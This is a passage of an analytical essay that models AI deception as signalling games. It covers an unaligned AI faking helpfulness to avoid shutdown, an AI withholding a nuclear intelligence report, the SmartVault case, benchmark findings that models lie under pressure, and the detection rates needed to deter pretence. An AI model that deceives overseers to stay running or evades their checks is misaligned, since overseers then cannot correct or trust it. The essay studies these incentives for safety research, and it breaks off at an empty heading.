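Skyrms makes the same point about signals in general. In the simplest signalling games, signals have no meaning of their own, and players can swap them without losing information. In the shutdown game the reversed code is not an equilibrium, since an unaligned AI could refuse to help and get 11 instead of −11. But a reversed code can be stable when the players' interests coincide. In one of Skyrms's examples, each of two signals lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3 in one state and leaves it unchanged in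 the other. In one equilibrium, the sender always uses the signal that lowers its payoff, and the receiver understands it perfectly. If the sender alone switched to the other signal in each state, it would avoid the 0.3 loss, but the receiver would then always choose the wrong act, which would lower the sender's payoff by 1.

Exaggeration works similarly if it is predictable. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, model a sender who wants a receiver to think highly of a firm, such as a manager reporting to investors. The sender is penalised both for departing from what the language prescribes and for leaving the receiver with a mistaken estimate. In equilibrium, the sender inflates its reports by an average of β/c, where c is the weight of the first penalty and β is how strongly the receiver's estimate responds to the report. The receiver subtracts this amount, so the average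 exaggeration misleads nobody. As c approaches zero, the exaggeration grows without limit, yet the reports come to reveal everything the sender knows about the firm. These reports would be the worst under a strict rule against literal untruths, but they approach truthfulness by Ward and colleagues' test.

In this model, error can come from noise in the language as well as from predictable exaggeration. The language is imperfect, so two firms with the same prospects may have different literally correct reports. A sender who follows the language more closely exaggerates less but passes on more of this noise, which the receiver can't see and so can't subtract. A literally accurate report can therefore lead the receiver to act differently than it would if it knew what the sender knows.

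All of this depends on the receiver knowing the signaller's policy. A human who meets the reversed AI for the first time and takes help as a good sign will run every unaligned AI and shut down every aligned one, for a payoff of −1, which is worse than they would get by ignoring the AI's behaviour. The policy still counts as truthful under the definition, and the mistake as the human's, because this human is not best responding. This is reasonable when the human has seen many such AIs and how they turned out. It is much less reasonable for a new system whose behaviour nobody has had time to study, because the people deciding whether to run it can't yet tell what its behaviour signals.

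### Whole policies and single acts

The following table compares some of the AI's possible policies in the shutdown game.

| AI's policy | Human's best response | Wrong decisions per 100 AIs | Value to the human of seeing the type | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help if aligned | Run the AIs that help | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Help if unaligned | Run the AIs that refuse | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Always help | Any rule for helpers | 50 | 1 | No |
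| Help if aligned, and half the time if unaligned | Run the AIs that help | 25 | ½ | No |

Helping appears in every row, so the act itself is neither truthful nor deceptive. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) define a signal's informational content as the probabilities of the possible states given that signal, as long as these differ from the prior. This content depends only on the prior and the sender's whole rule. For example, helping proves that an AI is aligned if only aligned AIs help, and has no informational content if all AIs do.

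For the same reason, one can't always say which type of AI is responsible when a policy isn't truthful. At the pooling equilibrium, an aligned AI helps both because it likes helping and because it wants to stay on, and the human rightly leaves it running. The human is mistaken only about unaligned AIs. But if the unaligned AIs kept helping and the aligned ones stopped, the human could tell them apart and the policy would be truthful, as with the reversed code. The policy isn't truthful because both types do the same thing, and a change by either would fix it. Ward and colleagues treat the two types as one agent with one policy, so under their definition "the AI" has the incentive to deceive, even when it happens to be aligned.

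The definition also doesn't distinguish between rare and frequent failures. If unaligned AIs helped only one time in a million, the human would wrongly run one AI in two million, and the policy still wouldn't be truthful. The value of information does measure the size of the failure. Here, seeing the type would be worth a millionth of a point to the human, compared with a whole point if every AI helps.

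A later definition by the same researchers does identify individual cases of deception. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a signaller who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and a target who wants to attack only a weak signaller. At one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target never attacks. The 2023 definition adds conditions about belief and intention. Under it, the target always believes that the signaller is strong, but is deceived only when the signaller is weak, which happens one time in ten. The 2022 definition applies only to the equilibrium as a whole, at which the signaller has an incentive to deceive.

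## Side effects, silence and facts the signaller does not know

In the shutdown game, the unaligned AI gains by passing for an aligned one, which is close to what most people mean by deception. Ward and colleagues also apply their definition to two games that are harder to classify. In one, the AI gains nothing by misleading the human, and in the other it withholds a fact it doesn't know itself.

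### A prediction the human cannot read

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose AI operates many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. The AI chooses plans by predicting what the camera will show. Many plans are too complicated for a human to follow, and one that swaps the diamond for a fake might look as good on camera as one that keeps it safe. The humans would therefore like to ask the AI what it knows, but it may not store its knowledge in human terms. A human thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the AI may keep a record of what is at each point (x, y, z), which somebody has to translate.

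Ward and colleagues model this difficulty as a game. The diamond is in the vault with probability one half. The AI sees whether it is there and then sends one of three messages: "diamond", "no diamond", or a precise prediction in coordinates that the human can't understand. The AI gets 1 for the precise prediction and 0 for either plain answer. The human then guesses whether the diamond is there, and gets 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

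The AI always sends the coordinates, so the human learns nothing and is right half the time. If the AI gave the true plain answer instead, which is not a best response, the human would believe it and always be right. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence the guess. A human who could see the diamond would be right whatever the AI sent, so the influence disappears in the informed game and the AI has a signalling incentive. The informed human would also guess differently in half of all cases. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive the human at every equilibrium.

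The AI's payoff doesn't depend on the human's guess, so the deception is a side effect of pursuing that payoff. Even a small difference in payoff determines what the AI sends. It would still send the coordinates if a true plain answer had a payoff of 0.99, but it would tell the human where the diamond was if that payoff were 1.01. By the test of intention in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the AI doesn't intend the human's mistakes, because it would send the coordinates even if those mistakes were certain to happen anyway.

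According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), some philosophers think people can deceive by accident, but many others hold that deception is always intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not one means to. Even "mislead" doesn't fit SmartVault well, because the human knows that any answer is a guess, and puts the probability that the diamond is there at one half both before and after the message. Most people would probably say that the AI had failed to inform the human.

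The game also has to assume that the human can't understand the AI's precise prediction. Real coordinates would vary with the diamond's position, and a target who best responds knows the signaller's policy, so the human could work out which coordinates were inside the vault. The AI's policy would then be truthful. Ward and colleagues avoid this by treating the precise prediction as a single action that looks the same wherever the diamond is. In their model, a message that baffles the human is therefore equivalent to one that contains no information.

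People do face the first kind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its laser range readings to a human. The human sees everything the drone sees but can't tell the shapes of nearby objects from the readings. Better training might solve that problem, but no amount of training would help the human in the SmartVault game.

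Christiano and colleagues were more worried about false answers than unreadable ones. Suppose people train the SmartVault AI to answer questions about the diamond, using only cases where they are sure of the answer. The AI might learn to translate what it knows into human terms, or it might learn to say what a human would conclude from the video. Both get a perfect score in training. An AI that learns the second, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, says that the diamond is safe whenever the video looks fine, even when someone has tampered with the camera. A human who has watched the video learns nothing new from these answers, so this policy isn't truthful in Ward and colleagues' sense either. Ordinary speakers would more readily call this deception, because the AI says something false that it could correct.

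### A report the AI has not read

In the second game, an AI and a human are part of a nuclear command system. An intelligence report warns of an incoming attack (V = 1) with probability p, and otherwise predicts no attack (V = −1). The AI doesn't see what the report contains, but decides whether the human gets to read it. The human then launches a strike (D_T = 1) or doesn't (D_T = −1). The payoffs are

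U_S = −D_T for the AI, and

U_T = V·D_T for the human.

The AI never wants a launch, and the human wants to launch only if an attack is coming.

If the human reads the report, they launch exactly when it warns of an attack and always get 1. The AI gets −1 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 1 − 2p.

If the AI withholds the report, the human must decide using only the prior. Launching is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and not launching is worth 1 − 2p. The human therefore launches if p is above one half, which gives the AI −1, and does not launch if p is below one half, which gives the AI 1.

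The AI gets 1 − 2p by revealing. Withholding gets it 1 when p is below one half, so it does better to withhold, and −1 when p is above one half, so it does better to reveal. Ward and colleagues treat the AI as indifferent when p is exactly one half. Withholding then leaves the human indifferent too, and if the human tosses a coin, the AI gets 0, the same as by revealing.

| Chance of a warning | AI's payoff if it reveals | AI's payoff if it withholds | Human's payoff if informed | Human's payoff if uninformed |
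|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| p = 0.7 | −0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |

At p = 0.3, the AI withholds the report and the human never launches. An informed human would launch three times in ten, so the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about the report. At p = 0.7, the AI reveals the report and the human acts on it, so the AI has a signalling incentive but its policy is truthful. In both cases, the AI aims to prevent launches and does not know what the report contains.

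Ward and colleagues write that the AI withholds the report in every equilibrium when p is below one half. This is true only if the human responds sensibly to a missing report. Suppose that at p = 0.3 the human plans to launch if no report arrives. The AI would then get −1 by withholding and 0.4 by revealing, so it reveals. Because the report always arrives, the human never has to carry out this threat, and the two policies are best responses to each other. But the threat isn't credible, because carrying it out would give the human −0.4 on average instead of 0.4. Nash equilibrium doesn't exclude such threats, but the refinements that Ward and colleagues leave to later work would.

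Some philosophers think you can deceive someone about a fact you don't know yourself, although it may seem odd to say that the AI does this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. Michael talks Gertrude into a false belief, whereas the AI leaves the human thinking that an attack has a probability of 0.3, which is correct on the evidence available. *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a conceptual map for ethics, discusses preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as a separate concept from deception, and this better describes what the AI does.

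Under the definition, withholding isn't always deceptive. Suppose p = 0.7 and the AI can read the report but can't forge one. It will show the human every report that predicts no attack, because the human would otherwise launch. If it withholds every warning, the human can infer from a missing report that the report was a warning, and launches. The AI's policy is therefore truthful, because the human acts just as if they had read every report.

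### When the signaller has no duty to tell

The definition also applies whether or not the target has any claim to the information. Suppose an examiner knows which of two topics will be on an exam and prefers to keep it secret, while a candidate has time to revise only one. The examiner could tell the candidate, who would then revise the right topic. This game has the same structure as SmartVault, so under the definition the examiner has an incentive to deceive the candidate, but hardly anyone would say that examiners deceive candidates by keeping the questions secret.

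Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) explain the difference in *Honesty and Its Limits*. On their view, an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in the purpose of what they are doing together. A therapist who keeps his own beliefs to himself isn't being dishonest, because revealing them wouldn't serve the therapy. In another example, persecutors hunting St Athanasius meet him rowing on a river and ask him where Athanasius is. "Not far away," he replies, and rows on. His reply is true but dishonest, because he tells them less than the exchange requires.

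By this standard, the examiner is honest, since exams depend on secrecy. A person who withheld the nuclear report would be dishonest if their job was to keep the commander informed, but not if they worked for the other side. The payoffs and probabilities in Ward and colleagues' game could be the same in both cases, so the definition would treat the two cases alike.

### A target who would act the same anyway

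The definition can also miss cases that most people would call deception. Suppose the human in the nuclear game would never launch, whatever the report contained. The AI can't influence the decision, so it has no signalling incentive. The second condition for deception fails too, because the human would act the same way with or without the information. If p = 0.3 and the AI withholds every report, three times in ten the human thinks an attack is unlikely when one is on its way. Yet this policy counts as truthful, and so would one that replaced every warning with a forged all-clear.

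Nobody passes on everything they know, and most of what they leave out would make no difference to anyone, so a definition needs some way to ignore it. Restricting attention to decisions provides one. It also means that researchers don't have to find out what the target believes. They can show the target the missing fact, keeping the signaller's policy fixed, and see whether the target acts differently.

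People often want to know the truth even when they can't do anything about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the white lie of telling a dying person whatever they need to hear to die in peace. The dying person may have no decision left that the truth would change, in which case nobody could deceive them in Ward and colleagues' sense, though the encyclopedia treats white lies as intentionally deceptive.

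The result also depends on which decisions the modeller includes. Suppose the human who would never launch can evacuate the cities, and would do so if an attack were more likely than not. Suppose also that the AI doesn't pass on the report because doing so takes a little effort. The AI has no incentive to deceive if the diagram contains only the launch decision, but it has one if the diagram also contains the evacuation decision, because an informed human would evacuate three times in ten and an uninformed one never would. The AI's behaviour and the human's beliefs are the same in both diagrams. A false belief can affect a decision made many years later, which the modeller may not have thought to include.

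### Honesty and truthfulness

A signaller can fail to convey the truth because it hides what it knows or because it doesn't know the truth. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by defining an AI system as honest if it believes everything it states, and truthful if everything it states is true. They call a system "undeluded" if everything it believes is true, so an honest, undeluded system is also truthful. In practice, they count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

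Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but the error is his own because he had all the information he needed.

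Ward and colleagues say they based their definition on truthfulness, but they require more than Evans and colleagues do in *Truthful AI*. That paper's standard prohibits only false statements, does not depend on how any particular listener reacts, and almost always allows a system to stay silent. Both the accurate coordinates in SmartVault and the silence of the nuclear AI would meet it. Evans and colleagues also describe a broader ideal, which includes being clear and informative and not misleading people with true statements, but they consider it too vague to enforce. Ward and colleagues' definition of a truthful policy is closer to that ideal, and avoids the vagueness by referring to a particular fact and a particular decision.

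Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty partly because it is easier to check. An evaluator can compare a statement with the world without knowing what the system believes, or whether it believes anything. A developer could also make a system's beliefs hard to read so that it could lie undetected. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise calls honesty "operationally undefined" for systems whose beliefs researchers can't determine. Evans and colleagues also point out that several connected systems might produce a falsehood together without any of them stating something it disbelieved, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who doesn't know the facts.

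Evans and colleagues' other main worry is that a system could stay honest by changing what it believes. If training rewards both honesty and some false statement, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this "strategic delusion" and suggest that a system might even alter its beliefs on demand. Ward and colleagues base their definition on truthfulness for the same reason, since a system that manipulates its own beliefs could be deceptive while meeting some definition of honesty.

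### The cost of ignoring what the signaller knows

The referee example shows a drawback of this choice. Suppose the referee passes on the linesmen's call to an official who makes the final decision, that the player is offside half the time, and that both men get 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. At the best equilibrium, the referee repeats the call and the official follows it. If the referee always said "offside", the official would have to guess, so the referee has an incentive to influence the decision. An official who knew the truth would ignore the referee, so the referee also has a signalling incentive. The informed official would decide differently from the uninformed one one time in a hundred. Under the definition, the referee therefore has an incentive to deceive the official and no truthful policy available, although he wants the official to be right and has told him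 everything he knows.

Ward and colleagues suggest that a definition based on honesty would concern whether the signaller accurately conveys what it observes. One such definition would apply the same conditions to the signaller's observation instead of to V.

| Case | What the signaller sees | Incentive to deceive about V? | Incentive to deceive about what it sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartVault | V | Yes | Yes |
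| Nuclear report, p = 0.3 | Nothing relevant to V | Yes | No |
| Referee | A call that is right 99% of the time | Yes | No |

With this change, an AI is not dishonest when it fails to signal a fact it does not know. The SmartVault AI knows where the diamond is, so the change does not excuse it for explaining this poorly. The change does excuse deliberate ignorance. If the nuclear AI could read the report but chose not to, it would not count as dishonest for failing to signal what the report says.

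Evans and colleagues deal with ignorance differently. They would penalise only "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false, given its information and what AI could do at the time. One could similarly amend Ward and colleagues' definition to excuse a signaller when no policy open to it would have helped the target decide better. This would excuse the referee, but not the nuclear AI, which could have revealed the report, or the SmartVault AI, which could have given a plain answer.

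A standard that would be unfair as a basis for blame can still be useful in training. Friedl and colleagues imagine an infallible video review that checks the referee's decisions after the match and rewards the correct ones. He does best by saying what he thinks most likely, so rewarding truth makes him honest even though he is sometimes wrong. They also prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful policies are the same for a sufficiently capable system whose observations are enough to identify the truth. But the argument about rewards depends on the system being unable to predict any mistakes the reviewer makes. A system that learns to predict them may do better by telling the reviewer what the reviewer already believes.

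Truthfulness is a poor measure of honesty when systems differ in what they know. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks that pressured them to say something false, then asked them neutral questions to find out what they believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more under pressure (the correlation with honesty was −0.60). A test that scored only the accuracy of answers to neutral questions would have made these models look more honest. The benchmark covers explicit falsehoods but not omissions, so it wouldn't detect what the nuclear AI does.

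To address the worry about self-serving beliefs, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty requires more than saying what one believes. In their example, Suze wants her friend Jeremy to be happy, so without realising it she notices only what is good about his music. When he asks whether a piece is ready to show to a producer, she sincerely tells him that it is great. But Suze knows that she tends to flatter people and often can't tell when she is doing it. She therefore has reason to think that Jeremy wouldn't rely on her opinion for such an important decision if he knew how she had formed it, so she isn't fully honest. This notion of honesty would catch some cases of strategic delusion without requiring every statement to be true. However, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think it applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons, and using it requires knowing what the speaker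 believes about its own reliability. Ward and colleagues chose a functional definition to avoid settling such questions.

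## When misleading pays the signaller

The SmartVault AI misleads the human but gains nothing by it. An unaligned AI in the shutdown game gains 18 points by misleading the human, because it gets 9 for helping and −9 for refusing. Ward and colleagues show this for one set of numbers: staying on matters ten times as much as helping, half of all AIs are aligned, and the human has no independent way to check. They don't vary these numbers, but we can use simple arithmetic on the payoffs to work out when misleading the human would stop benefiting the AI.

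### How much is at stake

Let k be how much staying on matters to the AI, so that U_S = V·D_S + k·D_T. In the original game, k = 10. An unaligned AI gets k − 1 if it helps and the human leaves it running, and 1 − k if it refuses and the human shuts it down. It gains by helping if k − 1 > 1 − k, that is, if k > 1.

If k is between 0 and 1, the AI still prefers to stay on, but an unaligned one dislikes helping more than it dislikes being off. Every AI then follows its own preference about helping, whatever the human does, so the human can tell the types apart. This is the only equilibrium, however many AIs are aligned. A preference for staying on therefore makes an AI misleading in this game only if it outweighs the AI's other preferences.

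The same reasoning works when the human's response is uncertain. Suppose the human leaves a fraction q of helpful AIs running and a fraction r of unhelpful ones. Helping costs an unaligned AI 2 points and is worth 2k(q − r) in extra chances of staying on, so it pays if

k(q − r) > 1.

At k = 10, helping pays as soon as it raises the chance of staying on by more than ten percentage points.

In the shutdown game an AI either helps or doesn't, but many signallers can choose how strong a signal to send. *Lecture 3* of Wolitzky's (2024) game theory course at MIT gives a version of Spence's model in which workers choose an amount of education s, which costs a worker of productivity θ an amount s/θ. Employers pay each worker's expected productivity. Suppose productivity is either 1 or 2. A less productive worker who passed as productive would earn 1 more, but an education of s = 1 would cost that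 worker 1, which cancels the gain. The same education costs the productive worker only ½, leaving a net 1.5 instead of 1. Similarly, a form of help that took more than 20 points from an unaligned AI would deter it at k = 10, though the human would have to find one that aligned AIs didn't mind.

### What the target expects beforehand

Now keep k at 10 and suppose that 90% of AIs are aligned. If every AI helps, running a helpful AI is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the human and shutting it down is worth −0.8. The human therefore runs helpful AIs and, as before, would shut down any that refused. This gives unaligned AIs a good reason to help, and the pooling equilibrium is stable.

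Suppose instead that only 25% are aligned. If every AI helped, the human would shut them all down, so the unaligned ones would do better to refuse, since they dislike helping. But if no unaligned AI helped, the human would trust every helpful AI, and the unaligned ones would want to help. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with agents randomising.

1. Aligned AIs always help. Let h be the fraction of unaligned AIs that help.
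2. The human randomises only if a helpful AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned. This requires 0.25 = 0.75h, so h = 1/3.
3. Unaligned AIs randomise only if helping and refusing pay the same, so k(q − r) = 1. Every AI that refuses is unaligned and the human shuts it down, so r = 0 and q = 1/10.

One unaligned AI in three helps, and the human leaves one helpful AI in ten running. The human's caution depends on how much staying on matters to the AI. If it mattered twice as much, the human would leave only one helpful AI in twenty running. The share of unaligned AIs that help would stay the same, because it depends on the prior.

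The table compares the AI's average payoff, before it learns its type, with what it would get if it always followed its tastes and the human knew this.

| Share of AIs that are aligned | Unaligned AIs that help | Helpful AIs that the human runs | AI's average payoff | Average payoff if it follows its tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | All | 10.8 | 9 |
| 50% | All | Between 10% and 100% | Between −8 and 10 | 1 |
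| 25% | One third | 10% | −8.5 | −4 |

When only a quarter of AIs are aligned, the opportunity to mislead makes the AI worse off. An unaligned AI gets −9 on average whether it helps or refuses, the same as if the human could see its type. An aligned AI gets −7 instead of 11, because the human no longer trusts its help. Before learning its type, the AI would prefer to commit to following its tastes. Without that commitment, an unaligned AI would stop following them as soon as the human relied on it to do so.

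Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the AI still has an incentive to deceive at this equilibrium, even though an unaligned AI gains nothing extra from the pretence. The naive policy can't establish the required influence here, because it is now one of the AI's best responses. The reversed code can establish it, because an aligned AI would lose by refusing to help, and the human's decisions would then match the AI's type.

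The published example, in which half of all AIs are aligned, lies on the boundary between these cases, where the human is indifferent between running helpful AIs and shutting them down. Unaligned AIs will keep helping as long as the human runs at least 10% of helpful AIs. If the human runs a fraction q of them, the AI's average payoff is 20q − 10, which exceeds the naive policy's payoff of 1 only when q is above 55%. In Ward and colleagues' equilibrium, the human runs every helpful AI. If slightly more than half of AIs were aligned, the human would do better by running them all. If slightly fewer were, the human would run only about 10%, and the AI's payoff would drop from 10 to about −8.

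### Would the human carry out the threat?

When 90% of AIs are aligned, there is again a second pooling equilibrium, in which no AI helps and the human would shut down any that did. The intuitive criterion rules it out, as it does at even odds, because only an aligned AI could gain by starting to help.

Cho and Kreps motivated the intuitive criterion by imagining a speech in which the signaller points out that it would have no reason to take the unexpected action if it were any other type. The standard objection, which Wolitzky calls the "Stiglitz critique", is that if players can make such speeches, the speeches and the target's response to them should be part of the game. Later work reaches similar conclusions without the speech, using models where agents learn by trial and error. Signallers in these models sometimes try unusual actions, so targets learn from experience what those actions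 mean. One such model gives a stricter test than the intuitive criterion in every signalling game.

Another approach makes the target pay to observe the signal. Suppose 90% of AIs are aligned and the human must pay 0.01 points to see whether a particular AI helps. If no AI ever helped, the human wouldn't pay to look, so it couldn't single out helpful AIs to shut down, and aligned AIs would start helping. If every AI helped, the human would again not look and would run them all, so unaligned AIs would stop helping. In equilibrium, the human looks at one AI in ten, and 5% of unaligned AIs refuse to help. This is just enough refusals to make looking worthwhile, because 0.5% of all AIs are unaligned and refuse, and shutting one down instead of running it gains the human 2 points, for an average gain of 0.01.

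As looking lowers the human's payoff by less, fewer unaligned AIs refuse, and the outcome approaches the equilibrium in which every AI helps. If looking lowers the payoff by more than 0.2, the human never looks and all the AIs follow their tastes unobserved. Wolitzky reports the same pattern for Cho and Kreps's breakfast game, where the wimp almost always drinks beer if watching him lowers the other player's payoff only slightly.

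### The chance of detection

The human may also learn an AI's type from something other than its behaviour. Suppose this happens with probability d, that the AI can't predict when it will happen, and that most AIs are aligned, so the human runs helpful AIs whose type remains unknown. An unaligned AI that helps now stays on with probability 1 − d, so helping pays while

k(1 − d) > 1.

At k = 10, the human has to detect at least 90% of unaligned AIs to remove their incentive to help. The required rate is 50% at k = 2 and 99% at k = 100. Detection has to be this reliable because the human shuts down an AI caught pretending and one that refuses openly alike. The pretender's only additional loss is the 2 points it gives up by helping.

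A penalty lowers the detection rate needed to deter an unaligned AI from helping. If the AI loses another 20 points when it helps and the human finds out, it gets 9 − 40d on average by helping and −9 by refusing, so a detection rate of 45% is enough. The penalty has to apply only to AIs that helped. If it applied to every AI the human found to be unaligned, it would lower the payoff from refusing by the same amount, and the threshold would go back to 90%.

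Checks have a different effect when only a quarter of AIs are aligned. With a detection rate of 50% and no penalty, a third of unaligned AIs still help, because the human must be unsure about the helpful AIs that checks don't identify. The human runs 20% of these, up from 10% without checks. Until the detection rate reaches 90%, better checks make the human more willing to trust unidentified AIs but don't make unaligned ones more open.

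These calculations assume that the checks never give false alarms. Suppose that 900 in a thousand AIs are aligned, that all thousand help, and that a test flags 90% of the unaligned AIs but also 30% of the aligned ones. The test flags 90 unaligned AIs and 270 aligned ones. Since three quarters of the flagged AIs are aligned, the human does best to run them anyway, and the test deters nobody. The human would act on a flag only if the false alarm rate were below 10%. If only half of the AIs were aligned, the same test would flag 450 unaligned and 150 aligned AIs, and the human would shut down all of them.

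*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies imperfect detectors in a game where the receiver wants to guess the sender's type and both types want the guess to be wrong. Its main application is network security, where a defender can disguise a honeypot (a decoy computer) as a system in normal use, and an attacker may notice the disguise. If one type is much more common than the other, the receiver ignores both the message and the detector, so there is still a pooling equilibrium, in which both types send the same message. If the types are more evenly mixed, the receiver responds to the detector, and for almost all detectors there is no pooling equilibrium because one type would do better to switch messages.

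Pawlick and colleagues also found that detectors that catch more lies but raise more false alarms lead to more honest messages than detectors that avoid false alarms but miss more lies. In their numerical examples, the receiver does best when the two error rates are equal. In some cases, a deceptive sender benefits from a more accurate detector.

### Talk that costs nothing

Helping slightly lowers an unaligned AI's payoff. If it could stay on just by saying it was aligned, it would say so at any positive k. An aligned AI would say the same, so the human would have no reason to believe either of them. Economists call messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff "cheap talk".

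Cheap talk can still work if lying wouldn't help. Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, describe villagers whose hunt succeeds only if everyone joins in, giving each a payoff of 1. Each villager has a private cost of hunting, which may be slightly more than 1. Without talking, nobody hunts. If they first announce "yes" or "no", there is an equilibrium in which those with costs of at most 1 say yes, and everyone hunts if all the answers are yes. A villager with a higher cost gains nothing by falsely saying yes, because hunting would still not be worthwhile.

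Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between, where the two sides' interests overlap but differ. In the standard example, the sender knows a number t, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver who chooses an action a. Their payoffs are

−(a − t − b)² for the sender, and

−(a − t)² for the receiver.

The receiver wants the action to equal t, while the sender wants it to equal t + b, where b is the sender's bias. For example, t could be the right budget for a department whose head always wants slightly more. The sender can't simply report t, because if the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would gain by reporting t + b.

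Vague reports can be credible, however. Suppose the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains t. The receiver then chooses the middle of that interval. A sender whose t lies exactly on the cut between two intervals must be indifferent between the two reports, since otherwise senders just to one side of the cut would switch. The action this sender wants, t + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints. Writing t_j for the j-th cut, this gives

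t_j + b = (t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}) / 4,

which rearranges to

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the bias. With a bias of 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three intervals of lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 add up to 1 if x is about 0.133, so the cuts are at 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth interval is impossible, because the extra lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would already add up to 1.2. With two intervals, the shorter one has length (1 − 4b)/2, which is positive only if b is below 0.25. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from the sender. Dean derives the same rule with the bias in the other direction, which puts the longest interval at the bottom.

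Lower reports are more precise because a sender who wants a higher action has less reason to make them falsely. A sender whose t is at the cut of 0.467 would like an action of 0.517, which is equally far from the two available actions, 0.3 and 0.733. A sender with a slightly higher t says "high" and gets an action well above what either side wants. The sender can't correct this by saying "only slightly high", because senders with a higher or lower t would exploit any finer distinction that the receiver believed.

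Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium has this interval form under fairly general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof. Sobel and Crawford also showed, under further assumptions, that both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns t, and that the receiver does better as the two sides' interests converge.

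The sender would do better still if it could commit to telling the exact truth. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) points out that the sender's average payoff in this kind of game is higher with a fully informed receiver than in any equilibrium. At a bias of 0.05, the sender loses 0.0025 on average if the receiver knows t, and about 0.018 with three intervals. Like the mostly unaligned AIs, the sender is worse off because it can't make that commitment. This can happen without any false statements, since "t is between 0.467 and 1" is true whenever the sender says it.

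### Lies that cost something

Most real lies are possible but costly, unlike in cheap talk, where lying is free. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists several reasons why lying might be costly: an auditor may find the lie and impose a penalty, falsifying records takes work, and experiments suggest that people dislike lying. He added such a cost to Sobel and Crawford's model. In his main example, a sender with number t who claims to have number m incurs a cost of c(m − t)², where c sets how strong the cost is.

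As in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, nearly all senders exaggerate in Kartik's equilibria, but the receiver can work out the true number from most of the claims. Suppose b = 0.25, the point at which cheap talk stops conveying any information, and c = 1. A sender whose true number is t = 0.5 claims about 0.74. The receiver knows how much senders exaggerate and correctly infers 0.5. If the sender truthfully claimed 0.5, they would avoid the cost of lying, but the receiver would infer a number below 0.5.

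The size of the exaggeration comes from balancing two small changes. If a sender imitates a sender with a slightly higher t, the receiver's action rises, which is worth 2b per unit. The claim also has to rise, which costs 2c times the existing exaggeration for each unit. If m(t) is the claim made at t, the two balance when

b = c·(m(t) − t)·m′(t),

where m′(t) is how fast the claim rises with t. A sender with t = 0 has no one below to stand out from and tells the truth. Above that, the exaggeration grows towards b/c, which is 0.25 here.

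The claims eventually reach 1, the highest possible number, so senders near the top cannot distinguish themselves. With b = 0.25 and c = 1, everyone above about 0.66 claims to have 1, and the receiver chooses the middle of this group, about 0.83. The receiver therefore overestimates a sender with t = 0.7, who gains, and underestimates one with t = 1, who loses. Kartik proved that some pooling at the top remains however large the penalty for lying, provided that senders with larger numbers never make lower claims. Raising c shrinks the pool and reduces the exaggeration. If b is at least c + ¼, everyone claims to have 1 and the receiver learns nothing.

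Kartik's example is a stock analyst whose bank also does business with the company under review. The bank wants clients to buy the stock, but the analyst's pay and reputation depend partly on accuracy. The more they depend on accuracy, the larger c is and the less the analyst inflates recommendations. Gullible clients can also limit exaggeration. If some clients take every recommendation literally, an extreme exaggeration makes them react more strongly than even the analyst wants.

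Sobel's terms help separate wasteful exaggeration from profitable deception. A signaller performs a "charade" if it would act differently if the target knew the truth. A "bluff" is a charade that also deceives. Kartik's sender with t = 0.5 performs a charade, as does an able worker who takes a useless degree to prove ability, but neither deceives anyone. When every AI helps, an unaligned one is bluffing, because it would refuse if the human knew its type, and refusing would give the human a more accurate belief. The SmartVault AI doesn't perform a charade, because it would send the same coordinates to a human who could see the diamond.

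### When silence gives the signaller away

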